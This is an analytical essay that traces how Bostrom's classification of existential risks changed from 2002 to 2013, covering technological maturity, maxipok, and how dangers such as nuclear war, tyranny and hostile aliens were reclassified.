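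The extra rows changed how Bostrom classified some risks. In 2002 he classed a ten-year Reich as endurable. In the later grid, a short-lived global tyranny is crushing, and it falls short of an existential risk only because it does not last. The later grid seems clearly better because its columns describe how badly people suffer, while its rows describe how many people and generations are affected. The 2002 grid mixed the two, so it put a horrible but temporary regime in the same box as a thinner ozone layer.

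The later grid also helps with a complaint about the word "permanent". The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies points out that a civilization might be severely crippled for millions or even billions of years and then recover, which would not be an existential catastrophe under a strict definition. The later grid could include this case, since the damage might affect almost all future generations, although the definition printed with it still requires the loss to be permanent.

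### Four families of futures

Besides sorting dangers by size in the grid, Bostrom was considering where history might go. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) sorted the possibilities into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. Bostrom had circulated a complete draft of the essay in 2007.

A species can disappear by dying out or by turning into something else. Bostrom counted only dying out in the first family and left transformation for the section on posthumanity. He also distinguished extinction from very large disasters. Even if a disease killed everyone it infected and 95 per cent of the world's population died, there might still be survivors if some groups quarantined themselves in time.

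Bostrom seems to have made the common mistake of confusing the end of a civilization with the end of the species. In his essay, he wrote that the astronomer Martin Rees gave humanity no better than a 50 per cent chance of surviving the twenty-first century. The Future of Humanity Institute later warned in its reading list that Rees was talking about the survival of "our present civilization", which could end without human extinction or an existential catastrophe.

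### Could civilization keep collapsing for ever?

Every collapse in history has been local, and other societies have carried on. Bostrom asked what would happen if a nuclear war or an environmental disaster brought down civilization everywhere at once. The survivors might never rebuild, which would be an existential disaster. If they did rebuild, the new civilization might last, or it might also collapse. A later collapse could kill everyone, but any survivors would face the same possibilities again. Humanity could avoid both extinction and lasting recovery only by collapsing and rebuilding forever.

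Bostrom thought that an endless cycle of collapse and recovery would need a very peculiar cause. The cause would have to be strong enough to bring down every advanced civilization, including those that knew what had happened to their predecessors and tried to prevent it. A bad ruler or an unlucky war would not be enough, because some civilization would eventually have better rulers or better luck. But the cause would also have to be weak enough to leave survivors every time. He compared it to a "carefully calibrated homeostatic mechanism", which would keep civilization between two levels, somewhat like a thermostat.

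This cyclical pattern is even less plausible over a long time. Suppose that in each cycle there is a 1 per cent chance that civilization either dies out or reaches a posthuman condition. The pattern then has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 cycles and a less than 1 per cent chance of surviving 500, and it eventually ends with probability one.

Bostrom noted an exception, in which the chance of escape might shrink towards zero so quickly that the total chance over all cycles stays small. For instance, if it started at 1 per cent and halved with every cycle, the chance of ever escaping would be only about 2 per cent. It is hard to think of a mechanism that would cause this. Each civilization might use up resources that the next one needs, but that could easily end in permanent poverty instead of another collapse from the same level of development.

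Bostrom found it "hard to think of a plausible collapse" that people survive but that makes rebuilding permanently impossible. This was a more sceptical view than in his 2002 paper, which had listed resource depletion first among the crunches.

Bostrom nevertheless made unrecovered collapse and recurrent collapse two of the subclasses of permanent stagnation in 2013. This is consistent with thinking them unlikely, because a classification needs to cover unlikely outcomes too. Including an outcome as a subclass is therefore not evidence that it is probable.

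### Why a plateau is hard to keep up

Bostrom was also sceptical about plateaus, in which technology levels off before it fundamentally changes the human condition. If the economy kept growing at the pace of the previous half-century, the world would be seven times richer by 2050 and almost fifty times richer by 2100. He thought anyone who expected six generations of extraordinarily rapid change to stop now would need to explain why.

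Bostrom considered several reasons why humanity might never reach a posthuman condition. The laws of physics do not seem to forbid it. Technical difficulty could explain it only if the difficulty could not be broken into manageable steps and blocked every route, including biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence. Humanity might also decide to stop, but enough people would have to want this, no country or underground movement could carry on in secret, and the decision would have to hold for tens of thousands of years.

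A regime could perhaps enforce such a decision with mind control and constant surveillance. But Bostrom pointed out that technologies this powerful might change human life so much that the result would already be posthuman. This is a problem for the 2002 scheme, because the fundamentalist world government he had used as an example of a crunch relies on these technologies to prevent posthumanity and could bring it about by using them.

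The 2009 essay also blurred the line by describing posthumanity as a radical change in the human condition, brought about by technological or economic development. This definition no longer requires anyone to modify human nature. A very large population, very long lives or extensive control over what people perceive could each be enough. Bostrom admitted that his definition was vague and arbitrary.

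The essay also contains his "technological completion conjecture", which gave him a better dividing line for the classification. It holds that if research never effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He compared research to pouring sand into a large box. Where you pour determines which part fills first, but if you keep pouring, the whole box fills. He acknowledged that the conjecture could be false, because some possible technology might always remain too difficult to develop. But it suggests a natural end point for technological development, very close to what he later called technological maturity.

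### What the four families could not do

The families group futures by what happens, regardless of whether it is good. Posthumanity includes the best futures as well as worlds run for one selfish upload or filled with unconscious machines. To list existential risks, Bostrom therefore had to divide this family by value, and in 2013 he did so by separating futures that are flawed when humanity reaches maturity from those that go wrong later. Recurrent collapse and plateau could both be classed as permanent stagnation, since humanity fails to reach maturity in either case.

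In the 2009 essay, Bostrom also allowed that a posthuman civilization might fall back to a merely human condition. The annual chance of this would probably decline as the civilization spread through space, but the fall could be sudden. The 2002 category of whimpers covered only slow losses, whereas the 2013 category of subsequent ruination also covers sudden ones.

The definition of existential risk also began to refer to value. The 2002 definition included curtailing the "potential" of intelligent life. The 2009 essay changed this to its potential for "future desirable development", and Bostrom kept the idea in 2013. "Desirable" had previously appeared only in the definition of a shriek. Putting it in the general definition made clear that a future with highly advanced technology could still count as a catastrophe, but it also meant that people could not avoid arguments about value by discussing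 a class other than shrieks.

### The 2011 drafts

Bostrom brought this work together in *The concept of existential risk* (2011), a 41-page draft. In its abstract, he promises "an improved classification scheme". He uses the same words in the abstract of the published paper to describe the scheme that divides existential risks into human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization and subsequent ruination.

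Bostrom was still revising the paper that year. In December, a link post on the forum LessWrong, *Bostrom, "Existential Risk Prevention as the Most Important Task for Humanity"*, announced a "substantially rewritten" version with a new title. The first abstract had described the theoretical and practical challenges that various existential risks pose. The abstract of *Existential risk prevention as the most important task for humanity* (Bostrom, 2011) instead mentions maxipok, his rule of maximizing the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. The emphasis had moved towards the argument for making these risks a priority.

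Bostrom published that second abstract word for word in 2013, though the title changed again, from "the Most Important Task for Humanity" to the milder "Global Priority".

One reader who commented on the LessWrong post liked how the December draft separated pan-generational risks from other transgenerational ones, so the draft already had the extra row. The same reader also liked how it grouped the end of a simulation and contact with aliens as "external concerns". The four published classes sort outcomes by what happens before, at or after technological maturity, regardless of whether the danger comes from outside.

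Another commenter disliked the draft's use of "humanity", apparently because it covered all intelligent life originating on Earth. The commenter wrote that this would include an unfriendly artificial intelligence, while the word "humanity" has "many more warm fuzzies". Bostrom kept the broad meaning in the published paper.

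## The 2013 classification and its dividing line of technological maturity

Bostrom published the finished classification in the journal *Global Policy* in February 2013. He had also reworded his definition of an existential risk, though inconsistently. When he added the word "desirable" to the definition in *The Future of Humanity*, he presented the new wording as his original one. *Dinosaurs, dodos, humans?* (Bostrom, 2009), a five-page paper from the same year, omits the word.

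| | On extinction | On lost potential |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | would "annihilate" Earth-originating intelligent life | would "permanently and drastically curtail its potential" |
| 2009, *The Future of Humanity* | "annihilation" | curtailment of its "potential for future desirable development" |
| 2009, *Dinosaurs, dodos, humans?* | "extinction" | would "permanently and drastically curtail its future potential" |
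| 2013, opening definition | "premature extinction" | "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential for desirable future development |
| 2013, restated two pages later | "extinction" | "permanent and drastic failure" to realize its potential for desirable development |

Under the 2002 wording, permanently closing off a large range of futures could count as an existential catastrophe, even if all of those futures were horrible. The 2013 definition excludes such cases by adding the word "desirable."

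The 2013 definition includes extinction only if it is "premature", because everything ends eventually. If every extinction counted as a catastrophe, catastrophe would be certain and nobody could reduce the risk. In 2002 Bostrom had made an exception for a civilization that lasts until the universe runs down, and in 2013 he made it part of the definition.

Bostrom gave more than one cutoff, however, for when extinction counts as an existential catastrophe. The class of human extinction covers only extinction before technological maturity. *Existential Risks FAQ* (Bostrom, 2013) also counts extinction that comes before humanity has fully realized its potential for creating value, which could be much later. A civilization that died out a year after reaching maturity, without having fully realized that potential, would therefore have suffered an existential catastrophe, but of a different class.

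Bostrom also stopped requiring that extinction be bad to count as an existential catastrophe. In 2002 he treated the definition of a bang as implicitly assuming that being alive is no worse than not existing. If Schopenhauer was right that it is worse, the end of humanity would not be an existential disaster. In 2013 Bostrom counted every premature extinction, including any that would be fairly harmless according to some theories of value. He also allowed that an existential catastrophe could be beneficial, for example if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain to happen.

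The two 2013 wordings also differ slightly in meaning. The second better fits people who have every possible technology but live badly, because they have failed to realize their potential even though it may never have been destroyed.

### What "crushing" means in the enlarged grid

Bostrom enlarged his grid in the same paper. Existential risks fill its corner box because they are at least pan-generational in scope and at least "crushing" in severity, meaning they cause death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. He suggested plotting probability on a third axis.

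Bostrom wrote "at least" because both axes could be extended. He named a "cosmic" scope, for an event that would also destroy the potential for intelligent life to arise in the part of the universe it could reach. He also named a severity worse than death, but he explored neither extension.

The grid doesn't fit the classes perfectly. Bostrom placed a dark age in the transgenerational row under "endurable". A dark age that never ended would move up a row to pan-generational but remain endurable, so it would not be an existential risk under the grid. It clearly is one under the classification, because humanity would never reach technological maturity. The two agree only if "reduction in quality of life" means a reduction compared with what people could have had. Bostrom does not say this, but without this reading many of his examples fall outside the existential box.

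### Where maturity begins

Bostrom defined technological maturity as having capabilities that allow economic productivity and control over nature "close to the maximum that could feasibly be achieved", given enough time and no catastrophe. He thought a mature civilization could presumably settle space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology, and run emulated brains and artificial minds on extremely powerful computers.

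According to Bostrom, a civilization is mature if it could easily and quickly develop and deploy such technologies, even if it never chooses to. This is the most important difference from posthumanity, which in 2002 meant a society of people who had actually been enhanced. A society whose members chose to keep ordinary bodies and lifespans could be mature, and whether that outcome was also a catastrophe would depend on how good the society's future was.

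This answers much of the complaint that Bostrom treated remaining human as a failure, but he still wrote that permanently ruling out any such transformation of human nature "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe".

Nobody knows exactly where the line is, because nobody knows the maximum that technology could achieve. In 2009 Bostrom recommended a method that the engineer Eric Drexler called "theoretical applied science", which means working out from established physics what a machine could do even if nobody can build it yet. This can show that a civilization is still far from maturity. It is less good at showing that a civilization has reached it, since there might always be a technology nobody has thought of. If less turns out to be physically possible than Bostrom expected, the line is lower.

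Technological maturity also describes a civilization's capabilities, not its wealth. A newly mature civilization might own only one planet and nearby parts of its solar system. Because it could not expand faster than light, it would need billions of years to acquire even 1 per cent of the resources it could eventually reach. Bostrom therefore warned against judging such a civilization by how much good it does at first. It might do best to save its energy until the universe is older and colder, when some computations would be more efficient.

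Bostrom explained why he drew the line at technological maturity by comparing humanity to a rocket in mid-air. A rocket is fairly safe on the launch pad and can coast for a very long time in space, but in between it is burning fuel that will soon run out. Throttling back to hover would make the fuel last longer, but the rocket would still crash. He thought present-day humanity was in the same position and should aim for a sustainable trajectory, even if this meant passing through a less sustainable state. The analogy assumes that there is no way to land. A critic who thinks humanity could live well for a very long time at roughly its present level would reject that assumption and find the line at maturity much less natural.

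### Four questions

Bostrom gave definitions and not a procedure, but anyone can turn the definitions into four questions and ask them in order:

1. Did humanity end before reaching technological maturity? If so, this is *human extinction*.
2. Did it survive without ever reaching maturity? This is *permanent stagnation*.
3. Did it reach maturity in a way that was dismally and irremediably flawed? This is *flawed realization*.
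4. Did it reach maturity with good prospects that something later ruined for good? This is *subsequent ruination*.

If the answer to every question is no, humanity has avoided existential catastrophe. The questions cover nearly every possibility. Humanity could die out before reaching technological maturity, or survive without ever reaching it. If humanity does reach maturity, its future could be flawed from the start, or it could be promising and then either last or not.

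None of the questions is about speed, so how quickly a catastrophe unfolds no longer affects its category, either before or after technological maturity. If falling birth rates emptied the planet over five centuries before maturity, that would now count as human extinction, just as it would if an asteroid killed everyone.

Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, and "intelligent" to mean capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. This definition would include a new intelligent species that evolved on Earth after humans died out, a possibility he discusses, so it is somewhat unclear what it means for humanity to end. He evidently still counts human extinction as a catastrophe. A successor might never appear, especially if the great apes died as well, and it might lack the qualities that we have reason to value.

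### Stagnation

Bostrom divides permanent stagnation into three subclasses. In *unrecovered collapse*, civilization falls and never regains what it lost, perhaps because a resource essential for recovery is gone for good or because the human gene pool has irreversibly degenerated. A third possible cause is a discovery that lets tiny groups bring down any civilization and that nobody can erase from human knowledge. He thought the atomic bomb could have been this destructive if it hadn't required a rare and expensive material.

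In *plateauing*, development levels off for good below maturity, perhaps under a world regime that uses surveillance and brain-altering chemicals to make its own overthrow impossible. *Recurrent collapse* is the cycle of ruin and recovery that he had already argued was unlikely to last. (He added that if long series of cycles were common, it would be surprising to find ourselves in the first.)

Taken literally, the question about extinction would also cover nearly all of these cases. A humanity that never got far beyond its present technology would probably die out before reaching maturity, when the brightening Sun made the Earth uninhabitable, perhaps a billion years from now. Bostrom's treatment of recurrent collapse suggests that he would still call this stagnation. He says in a note that the cycles eventually end in extinction without maturity, but he does not classify them as extinction.

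The best rule is probably to ask which loss became permanent first, though some cases are still hard. Suppose a civilization collapses and its survivors dwindle for a hundred thousand years before dying out. This case had no class in 2002 and has two possible ones in 2013. It is an unrecovered collapse if the survivors could never have rebuilt, and human extinction if they might have rebuilt at any time until the last of them died.

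### Flawed from the start, or ruined later

A realization is "dismally" flawed if it allows only a small part of the value humanity could otherwise have achieved, and "irremediably" flawed if nobody can feasibly put it right.

In *unconsummated realization*, humanity has mature technology but never puts it to good use. Some of Bostrom's examples involve machines, but he also describes a small human population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem without using its great technological capabilities. Another example has vast numbers of very happy minds but lacks some other crucial ingredient of a good future. He suggests in a note that a mature civilization's failure to help wild animals might also qualify, if relieving their suffering is important enough.

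The miserable population is an awkward example because a mature civilization can deploy its technology quickly if it decides to, so it is not obvious why these people's situation is irremediable. Perhaps their politics or beliefs make the decision impossible. But if they could fix everything and never do, their flaw is not irremediable. Nothing later ruins their prospects either, so the answer to all four questions is no and the outcome counts as a success. Bostrom seems to have seen the case differently, since he wrote that it would be an existential catastrophe "if not reversed". Asking whether the flaw is ever fixed would have been a safer test than asking whether it can feasibly be fixed.

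In *ephemeral realization*, humanity uses its mature technology well at first, but the way it reached maturity means the good state cannot last. For example, humanity might already be divided when it reaches maturity and then split permanently into factions. War between them could make the future worse, and so could a race to colonise space in which they all use up resources to stay ahead. Even without fighting, the factions might waste a great deal by spending on arms and missing chances to cooperate. Reaching maturity might have been the last chance to form a singleton that could have prevented this.

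Subsequent ruination can look very similar, because in both cases a good period comes before a bad one. The difference is whether the decline was already on its way when humanity reached technological maturity. Bostrom suggests that the main source of subsequent ruination might be an encounter with hostile outsiders, such as extraterrestrials or the people running a simulation. Ruin of that kind is easy to distinguish from the decline of a civilization that was "doomed to degenerate". A civilization that started with a 50 per cent chance of splintering, and then splintered, is harder to classify, because it was not doomed but it is hard to call its prospects good.

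### Why Bostrom sets later ruin aside

Bostrom included subsequent ruination "for completeness" and said that nobody needs to worry about it for practical purposes. People today cannot affect what happens after maturity except by making sure that humanity reaches it in good shape. This is partly true by definition. If something people do now would cause a collapse long after maturity, then humanity reached maturity in a flawed way, and the collapse counts as an ephemeral realization.

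Bostrom also thought subsequent ruination might be very unlikely if humanity gets the setup right. A disaster on one planet could not kill everyone once there were many self-sustaining colonies in space. Fewer dangerous technologies would be left to discover. A mature civilization would be superintelligent, or would have superintelligent advisers, and could foresee and prevent many dangers. And if a civilization without a singleton always degenerates, one that has avoided flawed realization must already have solved its coordination problems, which would help it act against other threats.

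These are good reasons to expect fewer disasters, but they apply less to the outsiders whom Bostrom considered the main danger. For example, having many colonies would not help if someone shut down a simulation that contained them all.

The chance that a civilization keeps its prospects after reaching technological maturity in good condition still matters for deciding how much effort to put into the other classes of risk. If that chance is 95 per cent, reaching maturity in good condition is worth nearly twice as much as if it is 50 per cent.

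### Facts, values and the genie

Bostrom says that the criteria for human extinction and permanent stagnation are purely descriptive, while those for flawed realization and subsequent ruination are normative. A historian with no moral opinions could in principle establish that humanity had died out or had never reached technological maturity, but not whether a mature civilization had realized most of the possible value or only a small part of it.

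This makes "existential risk" a partly evaluative concept. Bostrom compares it to "democracy". People can tell that a black hole or a jar of sterile pebbles is not a democracy without making a value judgment, but they cannot classify some countries without taking a stand on what a democracy should be.

The descriptive classes still depend indirectly on a value judgement. The general definition requires the loss of *desirable* development, while permanent stagnation requires only that humanity never reaches technological maturity. Every case of stagnation meets the definition only if immaturity always means losing most of what would have been good. Bostrom states this premise in the FAQ, where he writes that fully realizing humanity's potential for value requires advanced technology. The word "fully" makes this fairly easy to accept, but it is harder to accept that a long, happy, moderately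 advanced history would be a *drastic* failure, and a descriptive criterion cannot settle whether it would be.

Since the normative classes depend on what is good, people can be wrong about them even when they have all the facts. An empty cave is unsafe to enter if you can't tell whether there is a hungry lion inside, and Bostrom argued that moral uncertainty creates risk in the same way. Suppose an event would reduce biodiversity and have no other significant effects. Someone who is sure that this would not be good, but unsure whether it would be bad, has a reason to prevent it.

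Bostrom then imagined a completely reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, he wrote, one serious existential risk would remain. People might choose a future that seemed best at the time but was dismally flawed.

The example is useful because it removes most of the usual causes of disaster. The genie makes no mistakes and nobody fights over the wish, so if things go wrong, it can only be because people misjudged what was worth wanting. People do regret getting what they wanted, which is a reason to doubt that a good future is simply one that everybody wants. The example assumes only that people who knew more, or had thought for longer, might have chosen differently.

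It also follows that almost any future could count as an existential risk if there is enough doubt about its value. Bostrom accepted that a situation could count even when everyone knows what will happen and nothing about it is in fact bad, provided that people can reasonably judge that it might be terrible. He was applying to moral uncertainty the same reasoning he applied to the first atomic test. This seems right as advice about caution, but it means that two reasonable people who agree on every fact may disagree about which existential risks exist.

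Bostrom's practical response was to keep humanity's options open. He wanted humanity to gain far more intelligence, coordination and technology without corrupting its values, so that its descendants could choose better than people can now.

### Maxipok

Under maxipok, someone acting to benefit humankind as a whole should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's 2002 wording was almost identical, with "okay" for "OK" and "existential disaster" for "existential catastrophe". Both times he called it a rule of thumb, since there are other moral aims besides preventing existential catastrophe. In 2002 he also called it a kind of satisficing rule, because the goal is an outcome that is good enough, with no ranking among acceptable outcomes.

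Bostrom contrasted maxipok with maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Extinction is the worst case whatever anyone does, because a change in the state of empty space that began a billion years ago in a distant galaxy might reach the Earth at any moment and destroy it. Maximin therefore implies that people should do whatever is most enjoyable if the end is near. Bostrom wrote that this would mean everyone should start partying, an implication he called tempting but implausible.

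The case for maxipok depends on the size of the loss. In his most modest estimate, Bostrom assumes that a billion people could live on Earth at a time for another billion years. If each person lives about a century, that comes to 10¹⁶ lives. Cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. (The FAQ gives at least ten billion for the same reduction, which looks like an arithmetic error.) He stresses that multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous values raises unresolved problems. Later critics have attacked maxipok for treating outcomes as simply OK or not OK.

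The 2013 classes make the chance of an OK outcome easier to calculate, because they follow one another:

P(OK) = P(maturity) × P(not flawed, given maturity) × P(not ruined, given a good arrival)

In an example with invented figures, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of reaching technological maturity, a 75 per cent chance of avoiding flawed realization if it gets there, and a 95 per cent chance of then avoiding subsequent ruination. The chance of avoiding all four kinds of catastrophe is therefore 57 per cent. Extinction and stagnation together account for 20 of the remaining 43 percentage points, flawed realization for 20 and subsequent ruination for 3.

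Anyone using maxipok needs a complete list of failures, because whatever the list omits will be treated as OK. For example, a hypothetical world government with sweeping powers might lower the risk of human extinction from 10 to 7 per cent but raise the risk of permanent stagnation from 5 to 10 per cent. Someone who counted only extinction would support it, because the chance of an OK outcome would appear to rise from 90 to 93 per cent. If stagnation is also counted, the chance falls from 85 to 83 per cent. Similarly, someone who applied maxipok with only the four 2002 classes would have treated a slow dying-out as acceptable.

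### Are the four classes equally serious?

Most earlier discussion had dealt only with extinction. Bostrom argued that the other three classes were "of comparable seriousness" because they too involved harm that was pan-generational in scope and crushing in severity. That is not a good reason as it stands, because nobody's life has to be crushed if civilization stagnates at a pleasant level, or if a world of very happy minds lacks some other ingredient of a good future.

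A better reason, which Bostrom gives later in the paper, is that even a steady inefficiency adds up to a vast loss over an astronomically long future. By his figures, a billion people living on Earth for a billion years would have 10¹⁸ life-years in total, while biological humans across the reachable universe could have at least 10³⁴. A plateau on Earth would therefore realize at most one part in 10¹⁶ of that potential. By Bostrom's way of adding up value, that loss is almost as large as the loss from extinction today.

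The same reasoning affects the conclusion of a well-known thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everybody. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only the larger war would end human history. This assumes that the survivors of the smaller war eventually recover. If they never did, the two wars would be nearly as bad as each other by Bostrom's measure.

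Flawed realization is less uniform. Suppose humanity spreads through the universe but achieves only 10 per cent of the possible value. Losing 90 per cent is comparable to losing everything, but what remains is equivalent to 10³³ good life-years, a million billion times as much as the billion-year plateau would contain. So the classes can involve similar losses but leave vastly different amounts of value. The amount left would matter a great deal to someone who had to choose between two catastrophes.

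The loss from subsequent ruination depends mostly on when it happens. A civilization ruined within its first billion years has barely begun to collect its resources, so it loses almost all of its possible value. If it has already realized half of that value, it loses at most half. Bostrom does not count a civilization's end as a catastrophe if hard physical limits cause it after humanity has realized "a reasonably large part" of its potential, but he does not say how large.

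All of these comparisons depend on adding up the value of lives, regardless of when people live. Bostrom tried to show that other moral views also favour preventing existential catastrophe, and they probably do, but they don't make the classes equally serious. The philosopher Robert Adams, for example, thought that people owed loyalty to the future of humanity as a shared project, which includes the search for knowledge, artistic traditions and the lives of their grandchildren. Extinction would end that project, while people on a plateau could continue most of it for a billion years. Bostrom also mentioned a duty to pass on what earlier generations left, which people on a peaceful plateau could fulfil until the Sun made Earth uninhabitable.

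## How nuclear war, tyranny, resource depletion and other risks changed class

When Bostrom replaced his classes in 2013, he placed several of his 23 entries from 2002 in the new classes in passing, but did not say where the rest belonged. Asterisks in the table mark his placements. The others come from asking the four questions about each entry, and Bostrom might not accept all of them. The table omits three entries that depend on superintelligence or uploads. It includes evolutionary erosion only as the race to colonise space, in which mindless probes could also compete.

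| Danger | 2002 class | 2013 class | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Bang | Human extinction or unrecovered collapse* | Whether anyone survives, and whether they rebuild |
| Misuse of nanotechnology, deliberate or accidental | Bang | Human extinction or unrecovered collapse | Whether the robots destroy the whole biosphere |
| Engineered germ | Bang | Human extinction or unrecovered collapse | Whether anyone survives, and whether they rebuild |
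| Natural disease | Bang | Human extinction or unrecovered collapse | The same |
| Asteroid or comet | Bang | Human extinction or unrecovered collapse | The same, which depends largely on the size of the body |
| Runaway warming | Bang | Human extinction or unrecovered collapse | Whether any of the Earth stays habitable |
| Physics disaster | Bang | Human extinction or subsequent ruination | Whether it comes before or after maturity |
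| End of a simulation | Bang | Human extinction or subsequent ruination* | Whether it comes before or after maturity |
| Resource depletion | Crunch | Unrecovered collapse* or plateauing | Whether civilization falls or merely stops advancing |
| Misguided world government | Crunch | Plateauing* or flawed realization* | Whether technology matures |
| "Dysgenic" pressures | Crunch | Unrecovered collapse* or human extinction | Whether the descendants could still develop science |
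| Technological arrest | Crunch | Plateauing or no catastrophe | Whether the missing technology was ever feasible |
| Repressive global regime | Shriek | Flawed realization* or plateauing* | Whether technology matures |
| Race to colonise space | Whimper | Ephemeral realization* or subsequent ruination | Whether the race was already unavoidable at maturity |
| Hostile aliens | Whimper | Subsequent ruination* or human extinction | Whether they arrive before or after maturity |
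| Something unforeseen (four entries) | One in each class | Any | The outcome |

Unrecovered collapse and plateauing are forms of permanent stagnation, and ephemeral realization is a form of flawed realization.

### Nuclear war

In 2002 Bostrom ranked nuclear war second among the bangs, although he doubted that it would kill everyone. He cites a report that John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped shape early American nuclear strategy, was absolutely certain that there would be a nuclear war and that everyone would die in it. President Kennedy reportedly once put the chance of war with the Soviet Union between one in three and even, but that figure doesn't measure the chance that everyone would die.

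Bostrom was also concerned that people might survive the war only for civilization to collapse afterwards. He did not know whether people reduced to a stone-age life would be any harder to wipe out than other animals. This is a concern because, by an estimate he cites, about 99 per cent of all species that ever lived are extinct.

A nuclear war could kill everyone quickly, or it could leave survivors who never rebuild. Only the first outcome fits the 2002 definition of a bang. Under the 2013 scheme, the first is human extinction and the second is unrecovered collapse. If the survivors do rebuild, the war was not an existential catastrophe, however many people it killed.

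The chance that a nuclear war would ruin the future therefore has two parts:

P(catastrophe, given war) = P(nobody survives) + P(some survive) × P(no recovery, given survivors)

Suppose, for illustration, that a nuclear war has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that any survivors have a 10 per cent chance of never recovering. The total risk of existential catastrophe is then 14.5 per cent, nearly two-thirds of it from failed recovery. The total would be about 6 per cent if the chance of failed recovery were 1 per cent, and 52.5 per cent if it were 50 per cent. Two people who agree about bombs, fallout and climate could therefore still disagree greatly about how dangerous a nuclear war would be.

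Resource depletion looks less like a separate danger in the 2013 classification. In 2002 Bostrom was mainly worried about depletion after some other cataclysm had destroyed modern technology. Nuclear war and resource depletion could therefore be parts of the same disaster, although he listed the war as a bang and depletion as a crunch. Anyone who estimated the two risks separately and added them might count that disaster twice. In 2013 it is a single case of unrecovered collapse, in which war destroys civilization and depleted resources prevent it from recovering.

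Moore (2016), in a popular summary of the 2002 scheme for the website Clearer Thinking, writes that resource depletion could bring down civilization without any earlier cataclysm. That could happen too, but Moore leaves out the problem of rebuilding, which makes the loss permanent.

### Tyranny and other ways to stop progress

Bostrom listed tyranny twice in 2002, as a crunch and as a shriek. In 2013 he again had two places for it, plateauing and flawed realization, but he had moved the boundary between them. It now depends on what technology is available, whereas it used to depend on whether people had been enhanced. For a regime that lasts for ever and wastes most of the future, the possibilities are:

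| | Technology stops far below maturity | Technology matures |
|---|---|---|
| People remain unenhanced | Crunch, now plateauing | Crunch, now flawed realization |
| People become posthuman | Shriek, now plateauing | Shriek, now flawed realization |

So a shriek could become stagnation, and a crunch could become flawed realization. A regime that gave people very long lives and sharper minds but froze research far short of what is possible would have been a shriek in 2002 and a plateau, a form of stagnation, in 2013. A regime that had mature technology but forced everyone to remain biologically ordinary would move from crunch to flawed realization.

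The new boundary can be hard to find in practice, because a civilization can be mature without using its technology. A regime's technology is mature if its engineers could build everything within a few years, even if the police stop them from doing so. If the regime banned research so early that nobody knows how to build these things, it has plateaued, though the people living under it might notice very little difference.

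Tyranny could also result from an attempt to prevent another catastrophe. Bostrom compared technological discovery to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a discovery that lets almost anyone cause enormous harm and has no effective defence. Preventing its use might require monitoring everyone in the world or censoring dangerous information indefinitely. Bostrom warned in a note that, without adequate safeguards, a power strong enough to do this would create "very significant existential risks" of its own, including permanent stagnation and flawed realization.

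Technological progress could also stop without anyone in charge halting it. Bostrom classed this technological arrest as a crunch in 2002 because becoming posthuman might prove too difficult. His 2013 definition of maturity refers to what "could feasibly be achieved", so the classification now depends on whether the technology was ever feasible. If people could have developed it but never managed to, they have plateaued. If nobody could ever have developed it, the maximum was lower than Bostrom expected, and humanity may have reached maturity without any enhancement. This is the clearest case in which an old existential disaster might not be one under the new scheme. The change also avoids the oddity of saying that humanity lost a potential it never had.

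"Dysgenic" pressures are also hard to classify. In 2002 Bostrom imagined a more fertile but less intelligent species, which he called *homo philoprogenitus*, though he did not expect it to evolve. In 2013 he gave irreversible degeneration of the gene pool as a possible cause of unrecovered collapse. But if the descendants could no longer develop language, science and technology, humanity in his sense would have ended, so the outcome would be human extinction even though many descendants were still alive.

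### Aliens, simulators and the race for space

In 2002, Bostrom classed hostile aliens as a whimper only because conquering a civilization spread across galaxies would take so long. Speed no longer affects the class in the 2013 scheme, so aliens who destroy a flourishing mature civilization cause subsequent ruination however quickly or slowly they do it.

If aliens arrived next year, killing everyone would count as human extinction, while confining people to Earth and permanently suppressing their technology would count as permanent stagnation. Bostrom had good reason to pay little attention to these cases, since he thought an early encounter with aliens was very unlikely.

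Bostrom also mentions in a note that aliens could hinder humanity's expansion, which would leave it with fewer resources to collect. The definitions do not make clear whether humanity would have lost most of its potential, or had less potential than it thought, if peaceful aliens had already settled nine-tenths of the space it hoped to use.

Bostrom also classed the race to colonise space as a whimper in 2002, although he thought people alive today might be able to prevent it but could do nothing about hostile aliens.

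In 2013 Bostrom also put the two risks in different classes. The race became an example of ephemeral realization, and hostile aliens became a source of subsequent ruination, which he set aside for practical purposes. The new division therefore follows his 2002 advice and seems more useful than the old one.

A race in which rival factions burn up resources is not always an ephemeral realization. If a united civilization flourished for a million years and then split for reasons that were not present at the start, the race would be subsequent ruination. If the factions began racing on the first day of technological maturity, the future would be an unconsummated realization, because there would be no good period to lose.

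In the 2002 classification, the shutdown of a simulation we live in was a bang whenever it happened, because it would always be sudden. In the 2013 classification, its class depends on when it happens. A shutdown next year would be human extinction, while one long after humanity had successfully reached maturity would be subsequent ruination. Bostrom still listed risks related to the simulation hypothesis among the important subjects for research in 2013. This is consistent with his advice not to worry about subsequent ruination, since a shutdown could come before maturity.

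The cause of the shutdown could also affect its class. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that humanity's own actions might prompt it. The simulators might, for example, end every simulation whose inhabitants start running huge simulations themselves, because these take too much computing power. A mature civilization that was bound to do this would have been doomed from the start, presumably without knowing it, so its end would look more like ephemeral realization.

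### From causes to outcomes

In 2002 Bostrom already defined the classes by outcome, but he listed causes under them. He put each cause in only one class, except for tyranny, badly programmed superintelligence and the catch-all entries. In 2013 he divided stagnation and flawed realization into more specific outcomes, such as recurrent collapse, but did not divide human extinction.

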